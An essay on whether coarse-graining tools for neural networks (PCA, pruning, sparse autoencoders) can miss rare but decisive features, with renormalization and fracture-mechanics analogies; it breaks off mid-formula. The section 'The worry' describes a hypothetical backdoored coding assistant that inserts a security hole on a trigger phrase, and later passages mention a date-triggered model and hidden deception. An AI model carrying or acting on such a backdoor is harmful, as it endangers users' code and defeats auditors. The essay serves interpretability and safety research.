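# Can the detail that coarse-graining discards be the detail that matters for safety?

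## What is coarse-graining, and what makes a detail irrelevant?

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description of a system with one that has fewer variables, by averaging over the rest or dropping them. For example, engineers describe a flowing liquid by its density, velocity and pressure at each point and leave out the positions of its molecules, which don't matter for most questions about the liquid. Physicists have a theory of when coarse-graining works, called renormalization, and some AI safety researchers hope to apply it to neural networks, which have far too many parameters to follow one at a time.

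A method that keeps whatever matters on average could drop the part of the network that produces a rare hidden behaviour, because a behaviour that appears on one input in a million barely affects the average. How serious this risk is depends on what "irrelevant" means, so we start with the word's exact meaning in physics.

### Blocks of spins

The standard example is the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of a square grid of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). The energy is lower when neighbouring spins agree, but heat scrambles them. The balance depends on a single number K, the strength of the coupling between neighbours divided by the temperature. When K is below about 0.44, ups and downs roughly cancel. Above that value, most spins line up and the grid is magnetized. At that value, called the critical point, the correlation length (the distance over which spins noticeably influence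 one another) becomes infinite.

The first of the two parts of a renormalization step eliminates fine variables. *Monte Carlo, blocking, and inference* (Di Carlo, 2024) divides a grid of spins into b × b blocks and replaces each block with a single spin, chosen by majority vote, with a coin toss for ties. If b is 3, nine spins become one, and their 512 possible arrangements become two. This permanently discards which spins were in the minority and where they were.

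The second part is rescaling. The centres of neighbouring blocks are b grid spacings apart, so dividing all lengths by b gives the grid of blocks the same spacing as the original grid of spins. In the new units, the correlation length is also smaller by a factor of b.

The blocks now make up a magnet themselves, and the couplings that would produce it generally differ from the old ones. Blocking changes the strength of the existing interactions and, as *Fundamental Aspects of Asymptotic Safety in Quantum Gravity* (2018) points out, also creates interactions that the original grid lacked. Di Carlo measures the change by simulating a grid, blocking it, and finding the couplings that best fit the result. Repeated blocking traces a path through the space of possible magnets, known as the renormalization group flow. A grid that starts out disordered flows towards zero coupling, where the blocks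 are random, while one that starts out ordered flows towards infinite coupling. A grid that starts exactly at criticality settles at a fixed point, a set of couplings that further blocking does not change.

Di Carlo's magnet has one coupling between nearest neighbours and another between next-nearest neighbours, and many combinations of the two are critical. These combinations all flow to the same fixed point, so the choice among them doesn't affect the magnet's large-scale behaviour. This is why quite different materials can behave identically near a phase transition.

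The vocabulary of relevance comes from what happens near such a point. Take a small deviation u from the fixed point, along one of the natural directions in the space of couplings. Each step multiplies it:

u → bʸ u

Each direction has its own exponent y. If y is positive, the deviation grows, and physicists call it relevant. If y is negative, it shrinks, and they call it irrelevant. If y is zero, the deviation is marginal. It stays the same to a first approximation, and only a finer calculation can show whether it grows, shrinks or stays constant. The distance from the critical temperature is the usual relevant variable. With b = 2, a deviation grows about a thousandfold in ten steps if y = 1, and shrinks to about a millionth of its starting size if y = −2.

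So a variable is "irrelevant" if its influence fades as the description gets coarser. We can usually set such a variable to zero, but physics also has "dangerously irrelevant" variables. Setting one of these to zero changes the large-scale result, even though its influence also fades.

### Relevant to what?

In *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons*, Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018) apply these methods to recordings from the mouse hippocampus and stress that the line between interesting variables and mere details is arbitrary. Renormalization studies how the description changes as that line moves. It does not find the correct place to draw the line or give any detail a fixed importance.

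Whether a detail is irrelevant also depends on the observable, the measurable quantity that the coarse description has to preserve. One spin among millions has a negligible effect on the magnetization of the whole grid, but the block description is useless if the observable is the direction of that particular spin. An everyday example is a hard disk, which stores files in a fine magnetic pattern that can't be recovered from the disk's average magnetization.

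Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) apply the same point to neural networks in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. A component can be relevant to one class of behaviours and irrelevant to another, so on their account a coarse-graining scheme must include a specified set of observables and an error tolerance for them. The scheme has separation of scales if fine details can vary within some range without changing the observables by more than that tolerance.

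Coarse-graining is easier in physics because distance gives an obvious ordering from fine to coarse, and because most interactions are short-range, which limits how far a small disturbance can reach. Neither is guaranteed in a neural network. Two components might count as close because they respond to neighbouring words or to similar inputs, and Greenspan and colleagues treat the right notion of scale for a network as something still to discover.

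### Directions, variance and the first cutoff

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, its activation. One can picture it as a point, or a vector, in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in this space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, write the activation h as a sum:

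h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

Here wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. Most of the strengths are zero on most inputs, so a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, though their directions then overlap somewhat. The linear picture is an approximation, and some features do not fit it.

Any coarse description of these activations needs a relevance criterion, which is a rule that ranks the details, and a cutoff, the point in the ranking below which the description keeps nothing. The oldest method in common use is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. If v₁, v₂, … are the variances along these directions, the first D of N directions have this share of the variance explained:

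F(D) = (v₁ + … + v_D) / (v₁ + … + v_N)

An analyst picks a cutoff D that brings F close to 1 and discards the rest. The criterion is variance over whatever data the analyst used.

Discarding the components with the least variance makes sense in a magnet, for a reason Meshulam and colleagues explain. When a system has the same statistics everywhere, its principal components are waves of different lengths, and in many such systems the shortest waves have the least variance. Dropping the low-variance components then removes short-distance detail, which is what physicists want to discard. Low variance corresponds to fine detail in these systems because of their structure, and nobody has shown that network activations have a similar structure.

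There is evidence that a feature's share of the variance in a network's activations can be a poor measure of its role in what the network computes. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The final layer uses both in the same way, to make a yes-or-no classification, but the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance in the second-to-last layer and the hard one for only about 5%. Judging importance by variance would wrongly suggest that the easy feature is ten times as important to the network.

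A feature can also have low variance because it is rare, even if it is strong when it appears. Suppose a feature has a direction to itself and appears with strength a on a fraction p of inputs. The variance along that direction is p(1 − p)a². A feature of strength 1 that appears on a tenth of inputs has variance 0.09. A feature ten times as strong that appears on one input in a million has variance of about 0.0001, so it ranks far below the first. Yet it may dominate the activation on the input where it appears.

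Greenspan and colleagues distinguish cutoffs that an analyst imposes from cutoffs that arise in training because a finite network can resolve only so much of its data. They count low-variance directions among the signs of the second kind, as evidence that many directions act as small fluctuations in the network. This is a reasonable guess for most low-variance directions, but variance barely distinguishes a direction the network never uses from one it uses once in a million inputs.

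### Pruning

Pruning deletes some of the network's weights, the parameters it learned in training, and the cutoff is the fraction deleted. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, often over several rounds with retraining in between. It implicitly assumes that small weights have little effect. *Iterative Magnitude Pruning as a Renormalisation Group* (2023) treats the rounds of pruning as renormalization steps.

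A more careful variant, which Greenspan and colleagues also discuss, ranks directions in parameter space by Fisher information, which measures how much the model's output distribution changes when the parameters move in a given direction. The method keeps stiff directions, which change the output a lot, and discards sloppy ones, which hardly change it. Fisher information is much more closely tied to behaviour than weight size is, but it is still averaged over data, so a parameter that matters only on inputs missing from the data will look sloppy.

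Pruning also differs from PCA in that it removes weights from the network itself. PCA discards detail only from the analyst's description of the network, which runs exactly as before.

### Feature dictionaries

PCA can return at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions, which is too few if the network represents more features than that. A sparse autoencoder gets round the limit. It is a small separate model that learns a long list, or dictionary, of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. In its basic form it computes

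z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)  and  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, z is the list of dictionary entries in use (its components are known as latents), and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

averaged over a large sample of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The coefficient λ, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, controls the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity.

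A short calculation shows which features count as relevant under this formula. Take a rare feature of strength a, at right angles to everything else, and give it a latent whose dictionary direction has length 1. On an input that contains the feature, the best setting of the latent is a − λ/2, which lowers the loss by (a − λ/2)². If a is below λ/2, no positive setting helps and the latent stays at zero. Averaged over the whole sample, the reduction in loss is p(a − λ/2)², where p is the fraction of inputs that contain the feature. The sparsity penalty therefore removes faint features, whatever their frequency. Rare features are at a disadvantage because the dictionary has a limited number of entries, and using an entry for a common feature usually lowers the average loss more.

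Dictionary size is thus also a cutoff. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of a "scientist" entry that splits into separate entries for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger dictionary. Shi and colleagues mention a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. They also repeat a warning from the makers of another set of dictionaries that finding 30 million latents would not show that 30 million features exist.

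A sparse autoencoder learns rare features slowly, even when its dictionary has entries to spare. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show that for an isolated feature active with probability ρ, the average training signal to its dictionary direction is proportional to ρ. Under plain gradient descent, the autoencoder therefore learns a feature 100,000 times more slowly if it appears in one input in a million than if it appears in one in ten. Adam, the optimizer used to train many sparse autoencoders, reduces this gap but doesn't eliminate it. Vafaii and colleagues propose an update rule that cancels the factor ρ under idealized conditions. On synthetic data with 16,384 known features, their method detected the rarest quarter of features better than the standard autoencoders they compared it with.

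This is progress on rare features, but the correction changes how fast training finds a direction. The objective is still an average over the data. The test set also had a million samples, so a one-in-a-million feature would appear about once.

The other weakness of the criterion is that squared error measures size. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) notes that these autoencoders may therefore neglect features that have little variance but play an important role in the computation. They can also devote many latents to a high-variance feature that the model hardly uses. Checking for this requires ablation, which means removing or replacing an internal component to see how the output changes. Shi and colleagues report that an ordinary sparse autoencoder devoted 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction, while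 a version trained to preserve the model's later computation and output, as well as the activation itself, devoted two. The researchers then replaced the component along that direction with its value from other inputs, everywhere after the first word or word fragment of the text. The output barely changed, so the model hardly used that direction there.

Ablation is the most direct of these criteria because it measures an effect on the output, though only for the inputs someone chose to run.

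### The worry

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a model that appears only in response to a rare input, called the trigger. For example, someone who tampers with training data might teach a coding assistant to insert a security hole when a certain phrase appears in the request and to write sound code otherwise.

Suppose the network represents that phrase along a separate direction that is inactive otherwise, and the analyst's data do not contain the phrase. The activations then have no variance along that direction, so PCA drops it. Omitting it adds nothing to the reconstruction error, so training a sparse autoencoder creates no pressure to learn it. Ablating it changes no output in the sample. Magnitude pruning might keep or delete the weights involved, depending on their size, which has no fixed connection with what they do. An auditor who worked from the coarse description would find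 nothing wrong, but the model would still insert the security hole when the phrase appeared.

Most of what a cutoff removes may well be noise, as it is in the magnet. But relevance criteria usually rank details by their average contribution to some measure over ordinary inputs. A low rank limits how much that average can change when the detail is removed. It doesn't limit the change on any single rare input, so even the lowest-ranked detail can determine whether the model produces a catastrophic output.

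## Why can a description that is accurate on average miss a catastrophe?

Some invented numbers illustrate how this happens. Suppose the coding assistant's hidden phrase turns up by accident in one request in a million, and each time activates a feature with strength 10 along a direction of its own. The same layer has 1,000 ordinary directions, each with variance 1, and the feature fires independently of all of them.

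The formula p(1 − p)a² gives this feature a variance of about 0.0001, one ten-thousandth that of any ordinary direction, so PCA ranks it last. A description that keeps the 1,000 ordinary directions and drops this one explains 99.99999% of the variance.

Now suppose that using this description to predict the network's output adds 5 units of loss whenever the feature fires, and none otherwise. With the usual logarithmic loss, this is a large error, because it means giving the actual output about 150 times too little probability. But the average loss rises by only 0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005. If the loss varies by about 1 unit from one input to the next, an analyst would need about 40 billion test inputs to reduce the sampling error to that size. Comparing the description with the network on the same inputs is much more efficient, but the analyst would still need about a million inputs to expect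 a single firing.

The 1,000 retained directions also contain no trace of the phrase, so the best guess from them is always "absent", which is right 99.9999% of the time. Tembine (2026), in *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis*, proves a general version of this. If a rare, costly outcome depends only on discarded coordinates, and these are independent of the retained ones, then the best possible classifier using the retained coordinates gives the same answer for every input. Tembine calls these conditions the worst-case configuration, and they are strong assumptions. In a real network, a rare feature may well leave traces in directions that PCA keeps.

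### From one in a million to a hundred a day

If the assistant receives 100 million requests a day, the feature fires about 100 times a day. A test set of 1,000 requests has roughly a 0.1% chance of including even one firing. These are realistic proportions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that safety test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful output, the probability of at least one among n queries is

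1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every pᵢ is one in a million, this probability is 0.1% for a thousand queries, 63% for a million, and practically 100% for 100 million.

The rarity can also come from the model's randomness. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a query the model refuses nearly every time may occasionally produce something harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, argue that current safety evaluations concentrate on finding bad inputs and neglect this randomness.

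A test that finds no failures doesn't show how rare failures are. If a behaviour is much rarer than 1/n, n random samples will almost always contain no examples of it (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*). The tester sees no failures whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, so researchers are working on ways to estimate such probabilities without having to observe a failure.

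### What a small average error guarantees

A small average error does guarantee something. Let E be the size of a description's error on an input, and let e² be the mean of E² over all inputs. Every input with an error of at least t contributes at least t² to that mean, so

e² ≥ t² × P(E ≥ t), and therefore P(E ≥ t) ≤ e²/t²

In the example, the description replaces the feature with zero and gets everything else right. Its error is 10 on one input in a million and 0 on the rest, so the mean squared error e² is 0.0001. For t = 10, the bound is 0.0001/100, or one in a million, which is how often the error occurs. The mean squared error alone therefore cannot give a tighter bound.

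An error of 0.01 on every input would give the same mean squared error, 0.0001, and would probably be harmless, so that figure can't distinguish the two cases. People often find a small mean squared error more reassuring than they should, usually because they assume that errors follow a bell curve. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, the probability of an error of 10 has more than 200,000 zeros after the decimal point. The extra reassurance comes entirely from this assumption about how rare large errors are, which is badly wrong for a feature that is almost always off but strong when on.

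To guarantee an expected count of less than one such error a day at 100 million requests a day, the average error would have to shrink until e² was below 0.000001. With a total variance of about 1,000, the description would have to explain more than 99.9999999% of the variance. The guarantee would still cover only ordinary requests.

More data wouldn't solve the problem. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center, describes a way to train a sparse autoencoder without samples, by calculating the loss analytically over a distribution that includes catastrophic inputs. Even then the loss is an average, so training may still favour features that help to model typical behaviour over a "lethality" feature that is informative about catastrophes but almost useless otherwise.

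A network can be almost perfectly accurate on average and still often make mistakes. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives the example of a network that has to report, for every pair among about a trillion features, whether both are present. In one configuration, the expected fraction of wrong answers is 7.1 × 10⁻²². But there are about 6 × 10²³ pairs, so the expected number of wrong answers is 427, and at least one answer is wrong on 85% of random draws. Being right about all pairs on a typical input is a stricter requirement than being right about a typical pair, and being right on every input is stricter again. The stricter requirements take a wider network. The strictest is necessary when someone who knows the network's internal directions can choose its inputs.

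### When the inputs change

The one-in-a-million frequency assumes that the phrase appears by accident. An attacker who knows the phrase can type it into every request, and its rarity in ordinary use then offers no protection.

The general rule is short. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the old distribution, q(x) its probability under the new one, and L(x) the loss on that input. Then

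average of L under q = average of [q(x)/p(x)] × L(x) under p

The average loss under a new input distribution q is the average under the old distribution p with each input's loss weighted by its likelihood ratio, q(x)/p(x). Wu and Hilton use the same identity to estimate the probability of a rare event, by sampling from a distribution in which the event is common and then reweighting the results to correct for the change.

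Suppose the phrase comes to appear in 1% of requests, perhaps because somebody has published it. The likelihood ratio for those requests is 0.01/0.000001 = 10,000, and the added loss rises from 0.000005 to 0.05. The feature's variance changes too:

| Source of the requests | Frequency of the phrase | Variance of the feature | Added average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000005 |
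| Users after the phrase spreads | 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| An attacker who always types it | every request | 0 | 5 |

At 1%, the feature has about as much variance as an ordinary direction, although nothing inside the network has changed. Parulekar and Liu (2026) observe in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that how rare a failure is often depends on the inputs in this way. In the last row, the feature fires on every request, so it doesn't vary, and PCA run on the attacker's requests alone would drop it again.

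By the same formula, if no input becomes more than R times as likely, the added loss grows at most R-fold. With R = 2, the added loss in the example would be at most 0.00001. An average over ordinary data is therefore good evidence about slightly different data, but weak evidence about a threat distribution (the inputs to expect under misuse, attack or unusual deployment), where R may be in the millions.

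If the old distribution assigns an input zero probability, the ratio doesn't exist and the old average carries no information about that input. This can happen without an attacker. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The trigger would be missing from every realistic test until then and present in practically every request afterwards.

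### Rare, faint or close to a threshold

A small detail can also be decisive without being rare, if the network amplifies it later. For example, a second direction, also with variance 0.0001, might take the value 0.01 or −0.01 on every input. If a later layer multiplies it by 1,000, it moves the output by 10 each time.

According to *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), the importance of a direction is its variance times the model's sensitivity to it. Salfati, who works on model compression, projected the activations of GPT-2, a small language model, onto their leading principal components and measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better). The intact model's perplexity was 47. Keeping 256 of 768 dimensions preserved about 99.9% of the variance but raised perplexity to 145, and keeping eight preserved about 95% but raised it to 3,441.

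These results show that the discarded directions mattered, but not that the model amplified them. Salfati found roughly equal sensitivity across all 768 directions, and in that case the formula would make importance as concentrated as variance. Part of the explanation is probably that two directions alone account for 90% of the variance, so the percentage retained is a poor guide to everything else. Either way, the damage appeared in the average loss on ordinary text. Testing a description by its effect on the output can catch this kind of error, but not the one involving the rare phrase.

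The remaining possibility is that the outcome depends discontinuously on the detail. Suppose the same faint direction is not amplified, so it shifts a score by only 0.01, and the assistant runs a command if the score is above zero. The shift makes no difference when the other contributions add up to 5, but when they add up to −0.005, it moves the score above zero and the command runs. Language models have such a threshold wherever they pick the highest-scoring next word. If two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny change can change which one is picked, and the model continues the text from that word.

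*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes networks that fail this way. They learned an artificial prediction task in which a category changes when a sum crosses a cutoff. On naturally occurring positions, three of them had an average error of at most 0.0003 bits, well within the limit of 0.01. But all three failed the test because their predicted probabilities were off by about 0.25 on some specially constructed histories, twelve times the permitted maximum. In a separate count for related networks, 433 of 473 misread categories fell in a narrow band around the cutoff, and the others fell just below it.

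A single backdoor can combine all three. Its trigger may be rare, its internal signal faint, and its effect all or nothing.

### The case for dropping the detail anyway

For most purposes, dropping the feature in the example is the right decision. The description is exactly right on 999,999 of every million ordinary requests, and someone studying how the assistant sorts a list loses nothing by leaving the feature out. Greenspan and colleagues sketch a network that coarse-grains as well as a physical system does. For a given observable and error budget, only a few leading components would be relevant, and the low-variance tail could safely be dropped. They stress that networks don't automatically have this property, and they expect it to hold rigorously in toy models and under restricted conditions.

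Experiments on real language models also give some support for dropping details when average performance is the observable. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) cites work that projected language-model activations onto principal components without a significant loss of performance, in contrast to Salfati's result for GPT-2. Salfati also cites a finding that up to half the layers of some large models can be removed with minimal loss of quality. Performance and quality here are averages, so these experiments don't show what happened to behaviour on one input in a million.

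Keeping every such detail isn't an option either. Suppose the network has a million features as rare as the phrase, nearly all of them harmless, such as an unusual surname or a misspelled command. A description that kept them all would be about a thousand times as long as the original list of 1,000 directions, so it would no longer be coarse. An analyst can't pick out the dangerous feature by frequency or size, because the harmless ones are just as rare and just as small. Finding it takes some information about consequences, which is why some objectives give extra weight to harmful events.

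Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asks whether one would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure of not missing a deceptive mechanism. A commenter replied that someone who understood 99.9% could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. This would work in the example, because the coarse version of the assistant has no feature for the phrase and so can't act on it.

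The proposal is good in principle, but it needs a description accurate enough to perform the model's tasks. Another participant in the 2025 discussion knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20–50% of even the small part of a model it addressed. Another worry was that a reconstruction could preserve unwanted behaviour in the exact values of its activations. A cutoff based on average importance also removes rare safeguards as readily as rare backdoors. If a feature that fires once in a million requests makes the assistant refuse a dangerous command, a coarse version without that feature will run the command.

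## When do discarded details decide the outcome in physics and engineering?

Physicists and engineers have studied several systems in which a seemingly negligible detail decides the result. In some systems, the result depends on a small quantity in a way that breaks down at zero, as 1/u does when u goes to zero. This quantity need not be rare and can be present everywhere in every sample. In others, the result depends on something rare that hardly changes any average, such as a single long crack in a sheet of glass.

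### A coupling that shrinks but cannot be zero

The standard example of a dangerously irrelevant variable comes from magnets in more than four dimensions. Such magnets can't be built, but theorists can calculate their behaviour unusually well. The example may also matter for real materials, because longer-range interactions lower the dimension at which the same behaviour begins (Kenna and Berche, 2024, *Scaling and Finite-Size Scaling above the Upper Critical Dimension*).

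A system at a fixed temperature settles into the state with the lowest free energy. Near the critical temperature the magnetisation m (the average spin) is small, and the free energy is approximately

f = r·m²/2 + u·m⁴/4

The coefficient r is proportional to t, the fractional distance from the critical temperature, and is negative below that temperature. The quartic coupling u is positive. At the minimum the slope of f is zero:

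r·m + u·m³ = 0

Above the critical temperature the only solution is m = 0. Below it, the minimum is at

m = √(−r/u), which is proportional to |t|^(1/2) × u^(−1/2)

The exponent on |t|, which physicists write as β, is therefore 1/2. Because of the exponent on u, halving u raises the magnetisation by 41%, however small u already is, so u never becomes a sloppy parameter for this observable. At u = 0 the magnetisation is undefined, because f then falls without limit as m grows.

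Now coarse-grain the magnet into blocks of side b. In d dimensions, t grows by a factor of b² and u changes by a factor of b^(4−d). In five dimensions, each doubling of the block size therefore halves u, which makes it irrelevant by the usual definition. The magnetisation of the original magnet equals that of the coarse one times a conversion factor:

m(t, u) = b^(−(d−2)/2) × m(b²t, b^(4−d)u)

We can choose any b. Taking b = |t|^(−1/2) means coarse-graining until the temperature variable reaches −1, well away from the critical point. In five dimensions this gives

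m(t, u) = |t|^(3/4) × m(−1, |t|^(1/2)u)

Close to the critical temperature, |t|^(1/2)u is tiny. The natural next step is to replace it with zero and treat m(−1, 0) as a constant, which gives β = 3/4, or (d − 2)/4 in d dimensions. But m(−1, z) does not approach a constant as z shrinks. By the formula for the minimum, it grows as z^(−1/2). Keeping that factor gives

m ∝ |t|^(3/4) × (|t|^(1/2)u)^(−1/2) = |t|^(1/2) × u^(−1/2)

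and β is 1/2 again. In d dimensions the factor adds (4 − d)/4 to the naive (d − 2)/4, and the sum is always 1/2.

At t = −0.0001, leaving constants aside, the naive formula gives a magnetisation of 0.001 and the correct one gives 0.01. The ratio between the two grows without limit closer to the critical point. The coarse-graining was correct, since u does shrink towards zero, and the only mistake was to treat a very small u as exactly zero.

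The mistake affects only some observables. The susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnet responds to a weak field, is 1/r above the critical temperature. It doesn't contain u, so the naive calculation gets its exponent right. The specific heat below the critical temperature is proportional to 1/u, so the naive calculation gets its exponent wrong.

### How physicists found and repaired the failure

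Physicists noticed the problem because two theories gave different values for the exponent β. Above four dimensions, fluctuations near the critical point are weak enough for the simple free-energy calculation to give the right exponents, so β had to be 1/2. Renormalization, supposedly the deeper theory, gave (d − 2)/4. *Phase transitions above the upper critical dimension* (Berche, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) traces the repair to lectures that Michael Fisher gave in 1982. Fisher kept the renormalization calculation and blamed the discrepancy on a tacit assumption that its functions stay finite when an irrelevant variable vanishes. He judged that the phenomenon, "although not common, is not truly exceptional".

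The same assumption lies behind hyperscaling, a relation between critical exponents:

dν = 2 − α

Here ν describes how fast the correlation length grows near the critical point, and α does the same for the specific heat. Above four dimensions, ν is 1/2 and α is 0, but these values satisfy the hyperscaling relation only at d = 4. In five dimensions, the relation would require 2.5 to equal 2. According to *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, mathematicians have proved that hyperscaling fails for Ising-like models above four dimensions.

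Fisher's repair covered infinite magnets, but simulations use finite ones. The usual rule for a grid with L spins along each side, called finite-size scaling, is to replace the correlation length with L. It predicts that the susceptibility at the critical point grows as L². Kurt Binder's simulations of a five-dimensional Ising magnet in 1985, with each face connected to the opposite one, showed growth as L^(5/2). Doubling L thus multiplied the susceptibility by 5.7 instead of 4. Kenna and Berche derive the observed growth from the free energy:

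χ = √(2/(3u)) × L^(d/2)

The coupling u is again in the denominator, so the susceptibility of a finite magnet depends on u at the critical point, even though discarding u had seemed safe when calculating the susceptibility of an infinite magnet.

In the mid-1980s Binder and three colleagues extended Fisher's idea to finite magnets, but they assumed that the correlation length could not exceed L. Édouard Brézin had already calculated that in five dimensions, with the same boundaries, the correlation length grows as L^(5/4). In the decades since, physicists have argued about which observables depend on u, even in a model this simple. Wittmann and Young (2014), in *Finite-size scaling above the upper critical dimension*, concluded from large simulations that the modified scaling applies only to uniform fluctuations, in which the whole magnet moves together. Langheld, Koziol and colleagues (2022),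 in *Scaling at quantum phase transitions above the upper critical dimension*, found that u does affect the correlation length, contrary to what most physicists had believed. Berche and colleagues consider the theory settled for connected faces but still incomplete for free ones.

### Stiffness and strength

A rare defect can greatly weaken a solid while barely changing how much it stretches. When a weight hangs from a chain of a million links, the chain's total stretch is the sum of the stretches of its links. If one link stretches ten times as much as each of the others, the total rises by only nine parts in a million. But if that link also breaks at a tenth of the normal load, the whole chain fails at that load.

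The chain's stiffness is thus a kind of average over its links, while its strength is that of its weakest link. A solid's elastic modulus, which measures its stiffness, also behaves roughly like an average, although the exact formula depends on how the parts fit together. Coarse-graining preserves the modulus well, but it usually loses the breaking strength of a brittle solid, because that depends on the worst flaw.

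The engineer A. A. Griffith explained why a single crack can matter so much. Alava, Nukala and Zapperi (2009), in *Size effects in statistical fracture*, give the argument for a thin sheet under a stress σ. A crack of size a relaxes the material around it, which releases elastic energy of

πσ²a²/(2E)

per unit of thickness, where E is the elastic modulus. Opening the crack also costs energy, because it creates two new surfaces. The cost is 2aG, where G is the energy per unit area of surface. The crack grows by itself once a little extra length releases more energy than it costs, which happens at the stress

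σ_c = √(2EG/(πa))

The energy a crack releases as it grows increases with the square of its length, while the energy needed to create new surface increases only in proportion to length, so a crack that starts to grow under a steady load keeps growing. A crack 100 times longer than another needs only a tenth of the stress to start growing.

The same energies show that the crack barely affects stiffness. A sheet of area A stores elastic energy σ²A/(2E), so the crack increases the sheet's stretch by a fraction of about πa²/A, or three parts in a million for a 1 mm crack in a square metre. But if all the other cracks in the sheet measure 0.01 mm, the 1 mm crack reduces the sheet's strength to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. An engineer who recorded only the average stiffness of each 10 cm square would find the cracked square about 0.03% softer than its neighbours, a difference that ordinary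 variation in the material could easily hide.

### The weakest link

Nobody knows the size of every crack in a beam, so predictions of strength have to be statistical. Leonardo da Vinci had already observed that longer wires carry less weight, and Alava and colleagues show how the modern explanation works. Let P(σ) be the probability that a single link breaks at a stress below σ. If the links are independent, a chain of N links survives with probability

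[1 − P(σ)]^N ≈ exp[−N·P(σ)]

For a long chain, only the weakest links matter. Suppose that at low stress P(σ) is close to (σ/σ₀)^k, where σ₀ is a reference stress. The chain then breaks below stress σ with probability

P_N(σ) = 1 − exp[−N(σ/σ₀)^k]

This is the Weibull distribution, and k is the Weibull modulus. A high k means that strength varies little from one specimen to the next. The average strength is proportional to N^(−1/k). For a solid, N is proportional to the volume, so at a Weibull modulus of 10, a piece with 1,000 times the volume has 1,000^(−1/10), or about half, the average strength. The chance of breaking at a fixed stress changes much more. If it is one in 10,000 for the small piece, it is about 9.5% for the large one.

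The strength of a long chain depends on its rare weak links more than its typical ones, which is the reverse of the usual case. Doubling the strength of the stronger half of the links makes almost no difference to the chain, so most of what the average link strength measures is irrelevant to the chain's strength.

Coarse-graining can still work, but it needs a different rule. In *Fracture strength of disordered media* (Manzato, Shekhawat and colleagues, 2011), a square block survives a given stress only if all four of its quarters do. If S_L(σ) is the probability that a block of side L survives, then

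S_L(σ) = [S_(L/2)(σ)]⁴

This step discards as much detail as a majority vote among spins does, but it keeps the minimum instead of the typical value. Manzato and colleagues tested it on simulated grids of electrical fuses, in which current represents stress and each blown fuse diverts current to others. They removed some of the fuses at random and raised the voltage until the grid failed, typically repeating this for 100,000 random grids. With 10% of the fuses missing, the rule predicted the strengths of larger grids almost perfectly from those of grids with at least 32 fuses per side. The weakest-link idea therefore held for large grids even though distant cracks affect one another.

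It doesn't hold for every structure. Alava and colleagues also describe bundles of parallel fibres, whose behaviour depends on how the load is redistributed when a fibre breaks. If all the surviving fibres share it equally, the strength per fibre approaches a fixed value as the number of fibres N grows, and its spread shrinks as 1/√N, so a few weak fibres hardly matter. If only the nearest neighbours take the load, one break can overload them in turn, so a few weak fibres can make the whole bundle fail, and the strength per fibre falls roughly as 1/log N.

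Bertalan, Shekhawat and colleagues (2014), in *Fracture strength*, found that the form of the Weibull formula is unstable under coarse-graining for many quasi-brittle materials, a class that includes concrete, because they accumulate substantial damage before they fail. They also found that engineers cannot derive the strengths of brittle materials such as ceramics simply by applying Griffith's criterion to the cracks present before loading. The fuse simulations suggest one reason. A few fuses blew before the final failure and joined neighbouring cracks, which made long cracks more common than at the start.

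### Why a variance does not fix a tail

Engineers often test some specimens, fit a standard curve to their strengths, and extrapolate to the rare specimens that fail at low stress. Manzato and colleagues call this dangerous. A curve whose failure probabilities are never wrong by more than 0.001 fits the data very well, but where the true probability is one in a million, it could be a thousand times too high. In their grid model, the distribution of strengths approaches a standard curve (the Gumbel distribution, not the Weibull) as the grid grows, but so slowly that 10% accuracy at two standard deviations from the distribution's centre would require about 10²⁶⁴ sites.

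Large deviation theory, the mathematics of very unlikely averages, explains the general difficulty. Take the average of N independent random terms, each with mean zero. For large N, the probability that it reaches some positive value x is roughly

P(average ≥ x) ≈ exp[−N·I(x)]

The rate function I(x) says how quickly the probability falls as N grows. Its formula is

I(x) = the maximum over θ of θx − ln⟨exp(θX)⟩

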